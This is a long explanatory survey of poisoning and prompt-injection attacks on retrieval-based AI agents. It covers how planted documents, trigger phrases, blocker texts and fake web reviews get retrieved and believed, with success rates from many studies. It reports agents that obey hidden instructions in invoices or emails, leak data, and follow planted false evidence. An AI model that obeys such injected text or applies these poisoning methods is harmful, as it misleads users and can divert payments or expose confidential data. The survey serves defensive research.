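# Retrieval attacks and context pressure in AI agents that rely on evidence stores

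## Evidence stores and the ways they can mislead an agent

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or an email client, reads the result and chooses its next step. Training gives the model general knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't cover events after a certain date or a company's private files. Developers therefore connect agents to evidence stores, which are external collections that they consult for facts, records or procedures. A store can hold documents, web pages, a knowledge graph (facts kept as linked entries) or memories the agent saved in earlier sessions.

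The standard way to use a store is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) paired a retriever with a generator. The retriever picks passages from a store, and the generator, a language model, writes an answer from the question and those passages. Their store was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words. They saw an advantage in the store being "human-writable", because people can change what the system can answer by editing documents, without retraining it. People who want the system to answer wrongly can also edit documents to do so.

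Suppose an office agent works from company documents, the web and its own saved notes, and can send email and prepare payments. An employee asks it to pay this month's invoice from a printing firm. The agent needs the supplier page in the company documents, which lists the firm's bank account. It also needs the rule in the payments policy that requires a phone call to the supplier before paying if the supplier's account has changed.

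### From a written page to a payment

The supplier page goes through six steps. Someone writes it, software stores it, the retriever selects it, software places it in the model's context, the model reads it, and the agent acts on it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path in much the same way, but ends it with a response instead of an action.

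A clerk in accounts writes the page. No later step checks whether the clerk copied the account number correctly, unless the company has added one that does.

To store the page, indexing software cuts it into chunks and passes each chunk to an embedding model. The model splits the chunk into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns them into a single list of numbers called an embedding. The model is trained so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The store keeps each chunk's embedding alongside its text.

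Retrieval starts when the employee's request arrives. The software embeds the request too and measures how closely its vector's direction matches that of each stored chunk. It usually does this with cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths.

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers (real ones have hundreds or more). If the request sits at (0.8, 0.6), the supplier page at (0.6, 0.8) and the canteen menu at (−0.6, 0.8), the page scores 0.96 and the menu scores 0. The retriever then returns the k best chunks, the top-k. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the whole step in one line:

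R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

Here E is the embedding model, q the request, Dᵢ each document in the store D, and σ the similarity score. The formula does not account for a document's truth, date or authorship. A false page worded to resemble the request could have the same embedding as the request, (0.8, 0.6), which would give it a score of 1 and rank it above the real page. With k set to 5, five such pages could fill every place in the results. The PoisonedRAG attack works on this principle.

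Next, software builds the model's context by joining the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, the retrieved chunks and the results of earlier tool calls into one text. The model's context window limits how many tokens it can process at a time. A question-answering system may build this text once per question, but an agent adds to it with every search and every opened file, so the text grows as the task goes on.

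The model produces its output one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on everything in the context so far. It does not look up the account number and verify it in a separate step. What it learned in training also affects the output, and can conflict with the retrieved text. Lewis and colleagues tested which source has more influence. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, built one index from each year's Wikipedia, and asked who held each office. With the matching index, the system got 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders right. With the wrong year's index it got 12% and 4%, so its answers depended heavily on the store. The generator had only 400 million parameters, though, which is very small by current standards, and the experiment doesn't show how a present-day model treats a document that contradicts what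 it learned.

Finally, the agent acts by entering the account number in the payment form. It may also save a note about the supplier for next month. The note is a newly written item, so the six steps begin again with the agent as author. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store an item from "activation authority", which is permission for that item to influence a later decision. A company may be happy to keep a supplier's PDF on file without wanting it to determine what the agent enters in the payment form. Nothing enforces this distinction in most of the path just described.

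### False evidence, hidden instructions and lost evidence

The payment can fail because the agent treats false content as true. If the supplier page carries the wrong account number, the retriever can find the page and the model can read it correctly, both working as designed, and the agent will still send the money to the wrong account. This is corpus poisoning if someone planted or altered the page, and memory poisoning if someone caused the agent to save the false number in its own notes. An honest mistake or an outdated page can have the same effect, and Lewis and colleagues conceded from the start that no external source is likely to be entirely factual. But a determined adversary words documents to match the question, which honest mistakes don't usually do.

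The agent can also obey instructions hidden in what it reads. The invoice might contain text, invisible to the employee, that tells the agent to forward the firm's correspondence to an outside address. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named this indirect prompt injection. They explained that retrieval blurs the distinction between data and instructions, because the employee's request and the invoice reach the model as parts of the same text, and the model can't reliably treat only the request as a command. They tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on a mock assistant built on GPT-4, which had search, email, an address book and a small memory. Bing Chat blocked some instructions when a user typed them, but not when they arrived in a web page. In another demonstration, the mock assistant saved part of an injection to its memory. After a reset,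 it behaved normally until a user asked it to read the last conversation, and then the injection took effect again.

These demonstrations show that the attack route exists, but they used prepared content and give no success rates. The same researchers found that their injections against a code-completion tool were much less effective inside larger programs.

False content and hidden instructions need different checks. A filter that looks for commands is unlikely to catch a false but plausible account number. Comparing the number against a trusted register can catch it, but that check will not stop a hidden command to forward email.

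An agent can also miss or lose good evidence. Suppose the supplier page is correct and the telephone rule is in the policy, but the agent has worked through sixty invoices and their email threads. It may pay without calling because the rule is now far back in a very long text, or because the software has replaced the older part of the text with a summary that omits the rule. The retriever may also have returned a distractor, such as the page of another printing firm with a similar name. These failures can happen without an adversary, and all are effects of context pressure, the strain on an agent when its text exceeds what it can use reliably or what its window can hold. Models tend to become less accurate as their context grows. There was a hint of this even in 2020, when one of the two systems that Lewis and colleagues built did best with 10 retrieved passages and worse with more, although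 the other kept improving.

Some failures fall between these types. Suppose the clerk once told the agent to skip the call because the clerk had just spoken to the printer. If the agent saves this as a standing preference, it will also skip the call next month, when nobody has spoken to the printer. Chen and colleagues regard such cases as central to the safety of agents that learn from experience. In these cases, a legitimate entry becomes unsafe because the agent reuses it for longer, or in more situations, than it was valid for.

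### Who can write to a store, and what they know

Four kinds of people can put material where the office agent will find it.

Members of the public can publish web pages, edit open sources such as Wikipedia, use search engine optimisation to raise a page's ranking, or email the company. A document uploader can add to the company's own files, as the printing firm does when its invoices go into the document store automatically. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, takes as its realistic case an attacker who can add a limited number of documents to a store that draws on a wiki, a web crawl or user submissions, but who cannot touch the retriever, the model or the defence. A user of the agent can influence its saved notes through conversation, which is most dangerous when several users share one memory. Google's guidance on agents lists poor isolation between users as one of the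 main risks of memory. An insider with editing rights can change the genuine supplier page, so there is no second, contradictory page for anyone to notice.

An attacker's knowledge of the system is separate from their write access. Researchers distinguish white-box attackers, who can inspect the retriever or the model, from black-box attackers, who cannot. White-box access to the embedding model lets an attacker calculate which change of wording would most raise a planted text's similarity score. Many companies use embedding models that anyone can download, so an outsider who guesses the right one can do the same. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives this as a reason to test defences against white-box attackers, along with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows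 how it works.

Studies use "black-box" to describe attackers with different knowledge and access. In the study just discussed, the black-box attacker cannot even send queries to the retriever. In *TriShieldRAG*, the attacker knows the target question and has write access, but knows nothing about the retriever or the model. In *RIPRAG* (2025), an attack based on reinforcement learning, the attacker knows only that the system answers questions and retrieves from a database, but can add documents and chat with the system, and so can learn from its replies which documents work. An attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the stated goal) measured in one of these settings therefore cannot be used as the rate for another.

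Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, offer a tidier scheme that sorts attackers by their access to the model's internals and their knowledge of the data. The four resulting types range from the "unaware observer", who can only ask questions and see the answers, to the "aware insider", who has both access and knowledge. Neither criterion covers whether the attacker can write to the store, which is the first thing to ask about planted evidence.

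Whether the attacker knows the question in advance also matters. An attacker who wants to divert one printer's payments can prepare for a single request, while one who wants to discredit the printer must affect any future question about it. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 cover attacks with broad aims like discrediting the printer or copying out as much of an unknown store as possible. Only 2 of the 56 defence studies address such attacks.

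### Correctness, availability and confidentiality

Computer security specialists traditionally classify attacks by the property they damage, and the same classification applies to attacks on evidence stores. The US standards body NIST uses it in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, which the OECD summarises under the headings of availability, integrity and privacy.

An attack on correctness, or integrity, makes the agent give a wrong answer or take a wrong action, such as paying the wrong account. An attack on availability stops it from doing legitimate work. For example, a planted document could lead the office agent to refuse every invoice from the printer. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an injected instruction could also slow an agent down by assigning it a time-consuming background task, or quietly corrupt its search queries so that it never finds what it needs. The employee could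 mistake the effects of corrupted queries for ordinary context pressure.

Attacks on confidentiality extract what the store contains, often without write access. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) distinguishes leaking a knowledge base, which only requires querying it, from poisoning it, which requires the ability to change it. In *Connect the Dots* (2026), the attacker is an ordinary user who sees only final answers and knows little more than the store's general topic at the start. The attacker asks a series of questions to try to reconstruct as much of the store as possible.

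In a narrower attack, the attacker tries only to learn whether a particular document is in the store. Arzanipour and colleagues define this as a game in which a challenger flips a coin to decide whether to include document d*, and the attacker sends a query, sees the answer, and guesses whether d* is in the store. The system protects its documents if no efficient attacker can guess correctly with a probability more than negligibly above one half. In a hospital, for example, the presence of a record can reveal that a named patient had a certain diagnosis.

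The agent's own permissions can also cause a leak. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a confidential document that was supposed to have been deleted. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide access uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

### The OWASP category

Practitioners now have a common name for part of this territory. OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software security risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025; OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts with the work. The sixth entry, ASI06, is "Memory & Context Poisoning". In Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by a co-lead of the project, the entry covers adversaries who poison RAG stores, memory or context windows in order to plant false knowledge,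 bias the agent's reasoning or trigger harmful behaviour across sessions or agents. (Two overview slides in the deck, one of them marked as a release candidate, have "Injection" in place of "Poisoning".)

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ASI06 separately from its first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack", in which hidden text redirects an agent's current task. Its example of goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions led Microsoft's Copilot to leak data without a click from the victim. Its example for ASI06 is an attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini. According to Sotiropoulos, the text planted in that attack could still produce wrong answers weeks later.

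ASI06 is a separate entry because the effects of these attacks persist. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of ASI06, illustrates this with MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code. The co-lead took part in that research. A developer copied a software project and approved the agent's routine suggestion to install the packages it needed. Malicious content from the project then reached the agent's persistent memory and global settings, and through them the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that the model trusts most. The content kept affecting the agent's behaviour in other projects and after reboots. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, responded by removing user memories from the system prompt. The case shows that such an attack is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

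ASI06 covers both false facts and planted triggers, but its definition requires an adversary. It therefore excludes an office agent that stops following the telephone rule after processing sixty legitimate invoices.

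## How a planted document is retrieved and believed

Most published attacks on evidence stores add or alter stored content before anyone asks a question, including 42 of the 64 attacks in the survey by Xu and colleagues. A false page must then be retrieved and believed to have any effect. For example, a fake supplier page diverts the office agent's payment only if the retriever ranks it in the top-k for the employee's request and the model then uses the fake account number instead of the real one. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*, and later attacks largely follow the same division.

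### Why an attack needs both conditions

Zou and colleagues state the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses M questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a false answer Rᵢ for each one, then looks for the set of planted passages Γ that maximises

(1/M) Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, Top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

D is the store before the attack, and D ∪ Γ is the same store plus the planted passages. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model's answer matches the attacker's and 0 if it doesn't, so the whole expression is the attack success rate over the M questions. The planted passages appear only inside the top-k term, so a passage can have an effect only if the retriever ranks it in the top k, and the model must also use it when answering.

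For a single planted passage, the success rate is therefore roughly a product:

P(success) = P(passage is in the top-k) × P(model adopts its claim, given that it is in the top-k)

If the first probability is 0.9 and the second is 0.6, the attack succeeds 54% of the time. This product leaves out questions on which the model would have given the attacker's answer anyway. The objective in *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a two-passage attack, has the same form.

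The two conditions can conflict. A copy of a question resembles it more than any other text does, but contains no claim for the model to adopt. Zou and colleagues tested the conditions separately on Natural Questions, a standard question set with a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. When they planted copies of the question, the retriever returned every copy, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Text that they tuned to push the model towards the answer, without regard to retrieval, never reached the top five results and succeeded 2% of the time. A plain false passage on the right subject can meet both conditions with no retrieval aid. Such passages succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions and 100% on HotpotQA, another question set, where the retriever almost always found them.

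### Five places in the results

Suppose the office agent's retriever returns five passages, and the five best honest passages about the printing firm score 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.75. The table shows what the model reads in four cases, the first with no false passages added.

| Planted passages | Scores of the five passages the model reads | Planted places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.77, 0.75 | 0 of 5 |
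| One at 0.88 | **0.88**, 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.77 | 1 of 5 |
| Five at 0.79 | 0.82, 0.80, **0.79**, **0.79**, **0.79** | 3 of 5 |
| Five at 0.88 | **0.88**, **0.88**, **0.88**, **0.88**, **0.88** | 5 of 5 |

A planted passage enters the top five if it scores above 0.75, the fifth-highest honest score. It takes only one place however high it scores, so four honest passages remain. To exclude all the honest passages, the attacker needs five passages that each score above 0.82, the highest honest score.

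But those four documents may not contradict it. If only the supplier page gives an account number, and the other three are old invoices and emails that don't mention one, the model receives two conflicting numbers, each from a single document. The attack therefore works best on questions that few honest documents answer.

In practice, a planted document can outrank honest ones by an even smaller margin. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests planted rules in a store of 60 rules for directing military drones and ground robots. The retriever returned three rules per request. For a request to secure all the gates, one planted rule scored 0.8436 and ranked first, ahead of honest rules at 0.8315 and 0.8215. For a report of an unknown vehicle, it scored 0.8310 and ranked third, so it still reached the model.

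The researchers filled this rule with words that the requests tended to share, rather than writing it for a particular request. This placed its embedding near the average of the requests' embeddings, and the rule reached the top three for 17 of 20 requests. Five planted rules took an average of 2.65 of the three places. The attacker knew the embedding model. The 17 out of 20 covers only the retrieval condition, because the researchers counted a success whenever a planted rule reached the model.

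### PoisonedRAG and the number of planted passages

PoisonedRAG gives each planted passage two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to lead the model to the false answer. A language model writes a short text that supports the false answer, and the attacker puts the question in front of that text to raise the similarity score. This version requires no access to the retriever or the target model. A white-box version uses the retriever's parameters to adjust the front part.

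Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each question and had the system retrieve the top five. They tested 100 questions from each of three sets, with stores of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO, a set based on web searches. GPT-4 did so for 97%, 93% and 92%. Before the attack, the PaLM 2 system had answered 70% to 83% correctly. White-box access hardly helped, because the version without it already got nearly all its passages into the top five. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. When they checked the Natural Questions results by hand, GPT-4's rate fell from 97% to 92%.

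These rates correspond to the last row of the table, where the attacker fills every place. Success fell when Zou and colleagues raised k above 5, because honest passages filled the extra places. Later studies reran the attack with fewer planted passages. Zhang and colleagues planted two among ten results and measured success rates of 32%, 76% and 51% on the same three question sets. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, allowed one among five and measured between 22% and 46%. The studies used different models and stores, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of PoisonedRAG's success comes from crowding out honest evidence.

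### Triggers and refusals

PoisonedRAG targets a known question, while the attack in *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) targets any request that contains a trigger, a short sequence of words that the attacker has chosen. The paper tests the attack on three agents that look up stored material before acting. One plans a car's driving, one answers questions in several steps, and one works with patient records. The attacker plants examples that contain the trigger and demonstrate a harmful action, such as a sudden stop.

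An optimisation procedure picks a trigger that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, where the request's nearest neighbours are the planted examples. It selects for a large average distance between triggered requests and clusters of ordinary ones, and for a small spread among the triggered requests. Requests without the trigger keep their usual neighbours, so the agent seems to work normally, and its accuracy on them fell by only 0.74% on average.

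In 81.2% of tests, the retriever returned only planted examples. When it did, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The intended harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of tests. The product of the first two rates is only 48%, so some of the harm occurred in cases they don't count. With one retriever, for example, the patient-record agent running on Llama 3 chose the attacker's action in 21.5% of cases but produced the harmful outcome in 65.6%. The main results don't show how often the same outcomes occur without an attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the 62.6% the planted examples caused. The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, which fits the retrieval rate but not the rate of harm.

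The attacker in this design needs white-box access to an embedding model, although triggers often also worked on other embedding models. The attacker also has to get the trigger into a request, for instance by making the request themselves.

A planted document can also stop the system from answering. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) built "blocker" documents, in which one part gets the document retrieved and the other makes the model refuse to answer. They tried to make the model reply that it lacks information, that an answer would be unsafe, or that an answer would be false or misleading. Their attacker doesn't know which models the system uses, but can query the system and edit one document repeatedly. The method changes one token at a time and keeps the change that brings the system's reply closest to a refusal. The resulting document contains no command.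 The retriever returned blockers for over 97% of their target questions and never for unrelated ones.

With k at 5, the model still sees four honest documents, which may well contain the answer. But a blocker doesn't have to convince the model of a different answer. Its effect is also hard to notice, because the employee can check a wrong account number against a register but has nothing to check when told the information is missing. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable, partly, they suggested, because those models readily decline questions that look unsafe.

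### Attacks with one or two passages

An attacker who can plant only one document per question must make it more persuasive than the genuine evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which works under this limit. In its simplest form, the planted text labels the correct answer as outdated and presents the false one as current. Genuine passages that give the correct answer then seem to support the attacker's claim, because an outdated source would give the same answer.

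ToxicRAG extends this into a longer account. The document first acknowledges the accepted answer, then describes invented events that overturned it and attributes the new answer to several authorities. Lu and colleagues tested the attack with k set to 5 on four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. It succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO. CorruptRAG's stronger version succeeded on 55% to 77% in the same tests.

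Lu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the retrieval figures behind these results, which count a hit when any planted document appears in the top five, even one written for a different question. This matters because their stores were small. For Natural Questions, the store held 115 to 127 honest passages and 100 planted ones. Five passages drawn from it at random would include at least one planted document about 95% of the time, so the reported hit rate of 100% is almost no evidence that a planted document ranks well for its own question.

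The MS MARCO store is more informative because it held 9,139 honest passages, and planted documents made up only about 1% of it. The retriever returned a planted ToxicRAG document for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of all questions. These figures suggest that the models adopted the false claim more than nine times in ten when the document was retrieved. PoisonedRAG's passage was retrieved for 88% of questions, but its attack succeeded on only 34% to 43%, which implies adoption in fewer than half of the cases where it was retrieved. The update story thus seems to gain more from being persuasive than it loses from being retrieved less often.

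The margins between attacks are less certain. Lu and colleagues ran each configuration once, and ToxicRAG scored 88% on Natural Questions in the main comparison but 71% in a later one with apparently identical settings. Its lead over the best rival was never more than 11 points, and Lu and colleagues do not claim that the lead is statistically significant.

InceptionRAG needs two documents, neither of which contains the false answer to the question. For example, one planted note might give the bank account of a firm that the company has never dealt with, and another might say that this firm and the printer share an account. Neither note gives an account number for the printer, but a model that reads both can infer a false one. A filter that checks each passage separately would therefore find little to flag.

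Zhang and colleagues planted such pairs in full stores of millions of passages, with k at 10, so that honest passages outnumbered planted ones by four to one among those retrieved. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the false answer to 88% of questions from Natural Questions, 90% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS MARCO. The inference accounts for only part of this, because the researchers also added an ending to each passage to lend it authority or prompt the model to connect the two. Without these endings, the rates were 42%, 66% and 40%. Some endings are worded as instructions to the model, which makes the attack partly an indirect prompt injection.

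For each question, the attacker can also test up to 25 variants on the target system, pasting the two passages into the query as if the retriever had already found them. With the same pair of endings for every question, success fell to 50%, 65% and 22%. The higher figures therefore apply to an attacker who can test variants on the system beforehand, which PoisonedRAG's attacker could not do.

### When the reader is an agent

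Zou and colleagues also tried PoisonedRAG on a simple agent that alternated between searching and reasoning. The attack's success rate fell from over 90% on each of the three question sets to 72%, 58% and 52%. A likely reason is that the agent words its own searches, which match the copy of the user's question in the planted document less closely than the original question would.

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied how false evidence affects the actions of security agents, which look for flaws in software and try to exploit them. These agents consult write-ups, in which people explain how they broke into a practice target or used a known vulnerability. The researchers planted false write-ups and counted the poisoning as successful when the agent's strategy depended on a claim found only in the planted text. Agents that adopted such a claim dismissed a real flaw, pursued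 a route that didn't exist, or attacked the right flaw in the wrong way.

The tests covered 11 practice challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities. In the real cases, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 adopted seven of the false claims and rejected four. Three of the rejected claims concerned well-documented vulnerabilities, such as Log4Shell, that the model already knew a lot about. An earlier model had accepted the fourth, about the Redis database, but Opus 4.6 cited specific knowledge against it. The seven adopted claims all concerned vulnerabilities from after the model's training data ended. They described how software behaves when it runs, which the agent couldn't see in the material it had.

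Park and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the Verification Boundary. Agents reject a claim that the source code in front of them contradicts. If the code doesn't show whether the claim is true, whether the agent accepts it depends on what the model learned in training. If neither the code nor the training helps, the agent adopts the claim. This is a plausible account of the generation condition, but the researchers assigned the real vulnerabilities to these three cases partly by looking at which claims the agent had adopted, which partly explains why the account fits the results so closely.

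In some tests the researchers gave the write-up directly to the model, and in others the agent had to find it with its own search. One false claim, about the SQLite database, succeeded when the researchers supplied the write-up but failed in the full run, where the agent came across code that contradicted it. In the full runs they also withheld correct write-ups where necessary, so that the planted one was the only one on its subject. Agents adopted planted claims less often when competing evidence was available. But none of them checked the exact software version or tested the claimed behaviour, although they had tools.

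An attacker who targets a knowledge graph may not have to outrank other documents. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) attacked a graph of 42 million entries that describes a large body of software, including which functions call which others. An agent sends the graph an exact query and gets back the records that match. To meet the retrieval condition, the attacker only needs write access and a correct guess about what the agent will ask for.

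In the main test, the researchers invented a chain of three functions, one of which supposedly cleaned user input before it reached a database. They then asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether the software was protected against SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes input text as commands. The models accepted the false protection in all 269 valid trials. If hedged answers don't count as acceptance, the rate falls to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stays at 100% for the others. Before the attack, the graph had no record of the function in question, so nothing in it contradicted the planted entries, much as when planted documents fill all five places.

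The acceptance rate depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question and how well they disguised the entries. When they asked three of the models for a general security analysis, acceptance fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. None of the three accepted entries with suspicious names, but all of them accepted every entry that competently imitated the graph's naming style. Planted records that recommended obviously insecure code rarely worked, because the models recognised the code as bad practice.

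Changing an existing record worked as well as inventing one. Three models accepted altered security details in 97% to 100% of trials, even when they could see the earlier version, because developers often change such details. The way the data arrived also mattered for one model, GPT-5.1, which never accepted the false records when Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues pasted them into a message but always accepted them when a tool returned them. A test that pastes planted text into a prompt can therefore understate the danger to an agent.

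### How far the results carry over to real systems

Most of these attackers know the question in advance, but they don't need its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 87%, 93% and 79% of them across three datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that the retriever returned both InceptionRAG passages for at least 99.8% of rephrased questions. On the open web, an attacker also has to get a search engine to index and rank the page, which these tests leave out.

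Many deployed systems combine embedding search with keyword search, which favours passages that share rare words with the request. A passage that repeats the question's words does well on both, although having to do well on two different scores should in principle make retrieval harder to manipulate. The store of 8,651 write-ups in *Poisoned Playbooks* used this combination, and the planted write-up still ranked at or near the top in the successful full runs. Park and colleagues didn't compare the combination with embedding search alone, so their results don't show how much protection it gives.

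A system may also use a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages by relevance. The closest evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, who tested PoisonedRAG against CRAG, a design that assesses the relevance of retrieved passages before using them. The attack succeeded 70% to 82% of the time, a lower rate than against the basic system but still high. A false page about the printer's bank account is highly relevant to a question about that account, so a relevance check gives no grounds for removing it.

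A larger store offers less protection than one might expect. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 95%, 100% and 94% of questions. A planted passage competes only with the k genuine passages closest to the question, and adding millions of passages on other subjects doesn't change the scores of those k. A very small store can still exaggerate how often planted passages are retrieved, as ToxicRAG's figures show. Results from a few hundred passages are therefore weak evidence of how an attack would perform on a company archive.

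The evidence on whether stronger models are harder to deceive is mixed. InceptionRAG succeeded on 46% of questions from Natural Questions with the small Llama 2 7B and on 88% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater ability to combine passages. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, by contrast, the newer Claude model rejected some claims that its predecessor had adopted. Both results make sense if a stronger model draws more conclusions from what it reads and also knows more facts that can contradict the text. The newest models in these studies, among them Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, are no longer the strongest available. But even a stronger model can't work out from general knowledge which account a particular printing firm uses this month, so it depends on the store or on a second source that the attacker can't write to.

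## False evidence on the web and agents that search

In March 2026, chatbots in China recommended the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that does not exist. The state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), had arranged for an industry insider to invent it for a consumer-rights programme. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), he spent one afternoon publishing reviews by fictional customers and experts, using Liqing, a program anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site. The tracker's invented features included "quantum entanglement sensing". Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending it, and three days later several were. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports just over ten fake articles.

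Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, relays a South China Morning Post report on the broadcast. In the CCTV test, two chatbots, which CCTV didn't name, ranked the Apollo-9 among their top choices when asked for smart health bracelets. ByteDance said that its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and Alibaba said the same of its Qwen model's reasoning abilities. The demonstration shows that the method can work, but CCTV staged it, and the accounts don't include a count of chatbots that ignored the product.

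Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the trade of shaping web content so that AI systems find and repeat it. It has a benign form, much like ordinary search engine optimisation, but also an abusive one. The abusive form is cheap, with three-month subscriptions costing between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year.

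A single false page can be enough to mislead chatbots on a subject that nobody else writes about. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a false article on a personal website. The article cited an invented championship and ranked the journalist first among technology reporters who eat hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. They probably found the page by searching, despite the title of Schneier's post, because developers don't retrain models that fast.

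### What repeated searching changes

PoisonedRAG and most of its successors target a system that searches once, usually with the user's own question. An agent on the web writes its own search terms, decides which results to open, and can search again if something looks doubtful. It can therefore cross-check a claim before repeating it. But each search is also another chance to meet a planted page. If a planted page turns up in 20% of searches, and the searches are independent, the chance of meeting at least one in ten searches is

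1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Checking a product by name can make an agent more likely to be misled. Pages about the fake Apollo-9 bracelet compete with thousands of pages about real products in a search for health bracelets, but they have almost no competition in a search for "Apollo-9", since only the attacker has written about it. An agent that searches for the name will find several pages that agree with each other.

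Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose an employee asks the office agent whether an unfamiliar brand of power bank is any good. The agent starts with odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) that it is, and a favourable review is four times as likely to turn up for a good brand as for a bad one. One review raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. Three independent reviews multiply the odds by 4 three times, giving 64 to 9, or 88%. If one marketer wrote all three, the second and third add nothing, and the probability should be at most 31%. False corroboration works by getting the agent to count such reviews as independent.

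### HAE-GEO

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to false evidence planted on the web. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, combines 72,039 real web pages with 770 planted ones, five for each of 154 invented brands. The brands cover eight categories, including sunscreen, power banks and children's shoes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about half of the planted pages from scratch and made the rest by adding the false claim to copies of real pages.

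The planted pages come in three versions, which use the same brands, false claims and number of pages and differ only in the apparent support for the claims. In the direct assertion version, a personal post or community page simply praises the brand. In the contextual camouflage version, the claim appears in a plausible buying guide, ranking or review that also contains true information. In the apparent corroboration version, pages of different kinds back the claim with invented ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback. Bi and colleagues reworked this last version after early drafts made agents suspicious, so it represents an attacker who has tested pages on agents beforehand.

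The researchers asked ten agents 120 questions in Chinese. Half are requests for a comparison or recommendation, and half are requests to verify something, such as whether a brand is reliable. Each search returns the titles, addresses and dates of ten pages, and the agent has to open a page to read its text. After ten rounds of searching and reading, it must answer.

From the record of each run, software determines which of five states the agent reached:

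- Exposure: a search result or page from the attacker showed the agent an invented brand.
- Adoption: before the final answer, the agent wrote something that treated the brand as a candidate or accepted a claim in its favour.
- Verification: the agent ran a search aimed at checking the brand independently, then opened a page that it hadn't seen before and that the attacker hadn't written.
- Recovery: the agent adopted the brand, then verified it, and did not endorse it in the end.
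- Endorsement: the final answer presented the brand positively, even if only as "worth considering".

The main measure, the fooled rate, is the share of exposed runs that end in endorsement. With Eᵢ for exposure and Yᵢ for endorsement in run i, it is

FR = Σᵢ 1[Eᵢ = 1 and Yᵢ = 1] / Σᵢ 1[Eᵢ = 1]

Runs in which the agent never encountered an invented brand don't count, so an agent can't look careful just because its searches missed the planted pages. Each agent ran once with a standard prompt to answer based on evidence, and once with a cautionary prompt. The cautionary prompt contains a warning about advertorials and fake brands, and instructions to look for official and independent sources and to admit when the evidence is weak.

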